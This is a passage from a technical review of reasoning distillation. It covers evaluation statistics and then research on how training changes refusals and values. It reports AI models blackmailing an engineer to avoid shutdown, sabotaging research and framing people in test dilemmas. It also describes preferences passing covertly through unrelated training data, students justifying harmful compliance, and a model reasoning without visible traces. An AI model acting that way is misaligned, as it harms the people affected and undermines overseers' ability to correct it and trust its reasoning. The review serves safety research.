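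OLMo did about as well in 2026 as in 2024, so the 2026 contest doesn't seem to have been harder overall. Qwen did ten points worse in 2026, which is what contamination with the 2024 problems would produce. But each contest has only 30 problems, and the two models may find different topics difficult, so the drop is a reason to investigate contamination but doesn't establish it. The safest main test for a new student model is a set of problems written after its base model was released, or generated by a program.

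### Loss and length

Earlier experiments showed that training loss can fall while a student model gets worse, and that loss on unseen traces can rise while the model improves, so neither can replace these tests. A test score from a single checkpoint during the early dip can also be misleading.

Longer output is another false sign of progress. Responses often get longer as a model learns to reason, but the length doesn't necessarily cause the improvement. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), judges wrote more as RL progressed, but adding a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens made the results about 3% worse.

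Length can also inflate scores when a language model does the grading. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in chatbot replies, GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word. One change to the chatbot shortened its average reply from 100 words to 66, and its score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. At that rate, the missing 34 words would account for about 0.23 points of the drop. When the researchers held length and prompt fixed, the drop shrank to 0.13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

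The same could happen in reverse after SFT on a wordy teacher. An evaluator can compare responses of similar length, or add a measure that doesn't reward length. But holding length fixed can hide a real improvement, because a better answer sometimes needs more words. Where possible, checking answers with a program is better than correcting a grader's scores afterwards.

### How much of a difference is noise

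Many of the scores in this field come from tests with 30 or 40 problems. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model solves half the problems on a 30-problem test, the standard error of its score is about 9 percentage points, and one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. On a 500-problem test, the standard error is 2.2 points.

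Some of this noise comes from the model's randomness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, and accuracy varied by up to 15% on AIME 2024 and 13% on AMC 2023. Averaging several attempts at each problem helps, but *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that the averages of two sets of five runs can still differ.

More attempts can't remove the noise from having so few problems. Let $q$ be a model's chance of solving a given problem, and let $k$ be the number of attempts at each. Then

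$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } q \;+\; \text{average of } q(1-q)/k}{n}$$

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of half of the 30 problems and a 10% chance on each of the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the standard error is 9.1 points. Eight attempts per problem reduce it only to 7.6, and unlimited attempts to 7.3. Repeated attempts give a precise score for those 30 problems, but that score may still be a poor estimate of the model's performance on similar problems.

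The share of problems that a model solves at least once can be even noisier than its average score. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* evaluated Qwen3-1.7B on a 30-problem contest with three seeds, allowing eight attempts at each problem. Across the seeds, the average score ranged from 20.4% to 27.1%, while the share of problems solved at least once ranged from 33.3% to 50.0%.

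The 51-point rise on AIME24 after long training on maths traces is far too large to be this kind of noise. The rise of about seven points after removing near-duplicate approaches from traces could be noise, since it amounts to only two problems.

When two students take the same test, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by looking only at the problems that just one of them solves. If student A solves $b$ problems that B fails, and B solves $c$ that A fails, the difference in their scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ if the students are equally good. Suppose $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 35 on a 500-problem test. A leads by 5 points with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would give a standard error of about 3.2 points and make the same lead look inconclusive.

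Scores also vary between training runs, and this variation can be larger still. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. Scores varied more between these runs than with any change the researchers made to the data or method. Yet all three students always reasoned in Greek, and their traces were similar in length. A single run may therefore be enough to show that a student has picked up a format. To show that one dataset teaches better reasoning than another, a developer should train at least three students on each and compare the difference in scores between the datasets with the variation among students trained on the same dataset.

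## What the training does to refusals and values

A student model can pass all of these tests and still have changed in ways they don't measure. Several experiments have found that training on material such as worked mathematics can unintentionally change which requests a model refuses. Developers also shape a model's behaviour deliberately by training it on model-written reasoning about how a model should behave.

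### Refusals after training on mathematics

Ren and colleagues tested refusals with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for harm, and only a score of 5 counted as compliance. They compared three base models with students trained on long maths traces and with students trained only on the final write-ups of the same solutions.

Training on the traces substantially raised harmful compliance in all three models, while training on the write-ups raised it much less. The problems and final solutions were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from including the traces.

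It is unlikely that the students trained on traces were just better at writing the detailed replies that earn a high harm score. The students trained on write-ups wrote better ordinary answers, yet their safety declined less. On AlpacaEval, a test of everyday open-ended requests, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 0.53 before training, 1.42 after training on traces and 2.11 after training on write-ups. The write-up students also scored higher than the trace students with the other two base models.

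The base models often gave a short refusal. Students trained on traces tended to start with warnings, then suggest an acceptable reason for the request, such as education, and finally comply with caveats. Rule-based detectors found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training on traces, 31.0% after training on write-ups and 6.3% before training. Across the checkpoints of the trace-trained student, the frequency of self-justification correlated very closely with harmful compliance (0.979).

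Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a student to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that the student then treats its own refusal as another obstacle. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that students mainly learn a way of working, but it is less well supported than the effect itself.

One problem is length, because a longer response has more chances to match a detector. Suppose each stretch of text as long as a base-model response has a 6.3% chance of a match. A response 16 times as long would then match with probability

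$$1-(1-0.063)^{16} \approx 0.65$$

which is close to the observed 67.3%. On programming problems, the trained 14B student's responses were in fact about 16 times as long as the base model's. Responses to harmful requests may have grown by a different factor, but the percentages alone can't separate a stronger habit of self-justification from longer output.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably rests on seven or eight checkpoints from one run, and many things change together during training. The students trained on write-ups also produced self-justifying phrases about five times as often as the base model, but with a much smaller loss of safety, so these phrases don't always lead to compliance. A more direct test would delete the self-justifying passage from a trace, let the student continue, and check whether it refuses.

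All three models were base models with no separate safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its safety a finished model would keep. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, also reports that training for reasoning can reduce safety.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

Self-justification is at least visible in the student's output, but a student can also acquire a trait from training text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give the teacher a prompt saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student often comes to name owls as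 its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified version of their theoretical argument suggests why. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher have parameters $\theta_0 + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction of the change that gave it the trait. On an unrelated prompt, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The two models' outputs differ by about $\varepsilon J v$, so one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ and a squared loss changes the student by

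$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J v, \qquad v\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because $v$ is then no longer the difference between the two models. It also covers only a small step, and it applies only loosely to a teacher that got its preference from a prompt.

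Later experiments suggest that sharing a base model matters a lot but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small base models, mostly from the Pythia family, and trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control. The last column gives those students' median rise in that probability, in percentage points.

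| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above what chance would produce, but transfer between different models was usually small.

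Researchers also disagree about which training settings allow subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The rank of these matrices limits how many directions the update can use. They found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

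Feng and colleagues also produced strong transfer in high-rank students by penalising large updates or by adding more distinct examples. With enough data, even full fine-tuning passed on the preference. So LoRA isn't the only cause, and a developer can't assume that keeping updates small prevents transfer.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends heavily on context. They trained one rank-8 student with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that called it ChatGPT. The student named a wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under the usual Qwen prompt. An evaluator who tested only one of the last two conditions would have missed most of the effect.

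These experiments used number lists and harmless preferences, so they don't show how readily long reasoning traces would pass on a more serious trait. Evidence from ordinary prose is mixed. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a model picks up a preference by training on filtered answers to everyday instructions, even when a model from another family wrote them. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference from the filtered text, so some of this transfer may come from imperfect filtering.

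The risk of passing on a teacher's preferences is highest for developers who use a modified copy of the student as its teacher, as in self-distillation. Tang and colleagues tested a similar method and found that preferences passed to the student more consistently than they did through numbers, and with less training. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Developers therefore need to test the teacher's behaviour as well as inspect the training text, because the student wrote all of that text and the preference came from the teacher's probabilities.

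### Teaching a safety policy through reasoning

Ordinary refusal training shows a model a harmful request and a refusal, with little explanation of why the refusal is right. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a two-stage method meant to supply that reasoning.

1. A model reads a request along with a written safety policy, reasons about which rules apply, and answers. The developers filter the results, remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the student on the reasoning and the answer.
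2. RL then rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly.

After training, the student has to recall the relevant rules itself. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that putting the whole policy in every prompt instead slows responses and can still fail if the model overlooks a rule.

In the original version of deliberative alignment, a model learns from its own reasoning, but later work often uses reasoning from a stronger teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* uses stronger teachers and finds that larger ones handled the training requests more safely. It traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model, so a student can still be unsafe even when its teacher is safe.

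*ThinkSafe* makes the case for using the student's own reasoning. Let $a$ be the probability that the student's response to a request passes a safety filter. Of all the response distributions that contain only accepted responses, the one closest to the student is its own accepted responses, in their original proportions. The KL divergence from the student is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\ln a$$

If the student responds safely 20% of the time, this divergence is 1.61. Safe responses from any other model give a divergence at least as large, and a larger divergence may mean more disruption to the student's other abilities.

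A student that nearly always complies produces few safe responses to keep, so the method steers the student towards refusal as it writes the training data. The steered text may no longer be exactly what the student would have written, so the optimum holds only approximately. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method made the model safer than GRPO did, with similar reasoning ability and in much less time. It came close to on-policy self-distillation on both safety and reasoning. These results are encouraging for repairing a small model, but refusing harmful requests is a fairly narrow skill and doesn't show that the student has learned values it would apply elsewhere.

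### Training on reasons at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. Anthropic had earlier placed models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, would serve their goals, and its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues mostly retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining data predates the publication of these tests.

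The researchers think the main cause of the misbehaviour was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model seems to have drawn on its pretraining and acted like an AI in a dramatic story. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

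The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the researchers generated thousands of them and kept only responses in which Claude behaved well. In a second version, they gave Claude instructions about ethics, honesty or human oversight when it wrote its responses, then removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethical issues more often. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

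| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

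In every response in the second row, the model declines to misbehave in a situation much like the tests, yet training on those responses had only a small effect. Training on responses with more ethical reasoning worked far better. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible response, because the researchers had turned off Claude's separate thinking mode.

The advice data is less like the tests. A user describes a dilemma, such as whether to loosen human control over a power grid's automatic defences, and Claude discusses it. The model takes no action and uses no tools. Claude wrote the scenarios from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act. It then drafted each response and rewrote it with the relevant section in view. This worked about as well as 28 times as much data on dilemmas like those in the tests. (The paper's introduction says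 the rate fell to zero, but its later comparison implies about 1%.)

The two kinds of data differed most on tests unlike the training data. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the rate of misconduct on those tests but did not reduce misalignment in automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data similar to a test can hide a problem without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, though the two models differ in many other ways.

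The evidence that training on reasons in particular helps is good but not conclusive. The instructions that drew out ethical reasoning also told Claude to be honest and to defer to people, so they may have changed the responses in other ways. Without the final rewrite, the advice data barely helped, which suggests that response quality matters more than the advice format. A cleaner experiment would delete only the explanations from the finished responses and train a second model on what remained. The advice data also resembles the tests more in theme than in form, because the prompts that produced it described the worry that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests.

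Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before any chat training. The documents were either about the constitution or fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and none targeted the test scenarios. Training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models stayed ahead of the baseline through later RL on harmlessness tasks. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form.

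The researchers checked whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed it. This is fairly weak evidence, because more training on the documents could independently improve recall and reduce blackmail. Some models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5.

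### Why results on generalisation differ

Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans and doesn't rest on a controlled comparison, but the team investigates misconduct in current models.

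The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on demonstrations close to the test, and their successes involved a few carefully built datasets and a limited set of evaluations. They don't claim the methods would prevent other failures, such as a model learning to exploit flawed rewards in RL.

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous, because the same good behaviour is consistent with several underlying principles. A student's earlier training can affect which principle it applies in a new situation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models could end up with different values. Explanations probably help by reducing the number of principles that fit the demonstrations.

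Fixes for well-defined problems seem to generalise more easily. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. Each of these failures already had public benchmarks, which a failure that nobody has yet described would lack. The agents optimised for several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged narrow fixes.

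### What to measure before and after training

A developer should run the same behavioural tests on the starting model and the trained student. For reasoning data, a useful control is a second student trained on the same problems and final solutions without the traces. If only the student trained on traces becomes more compliant, the traces are the likely cause. If a safety stage follows, the developer should repeat the tests after it, because the final model is the one people will use.

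Refusal tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. The evaluator should read the whole response, because harmful help can follow an opening warning. The evaluator should also count unfinished responses separately, because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers can look safe.

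For broader values, Chen and colleagues' checks are a useful model: the benchmark the training targets, another benchmark for the same failure, a longer audit and a test of general ability. At least one of the tests kept back for the final check should differ in form from the training data. If the training data was chat, for example, the test could give the model tools and a goal.

Hidden traits are harder to look for because the developer may not know what to ask. A reasonable start is to audit the teacher and then test the student for anything unusual, both with the training system prompt and with others. Feng and colleagues recommend combining direct questions with everyday tasks. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other replies.

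Reasoning traces can reveal self-justification, but a clean trace is weak evidence of good intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so misconduct may leave less evidence in the text.

A model that scores zero for misconduct may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no misconduct is $(1-p)^n$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 100 clean trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Trials that repeat the same few scenarios also give little evidence about how the model would behave in a new one.
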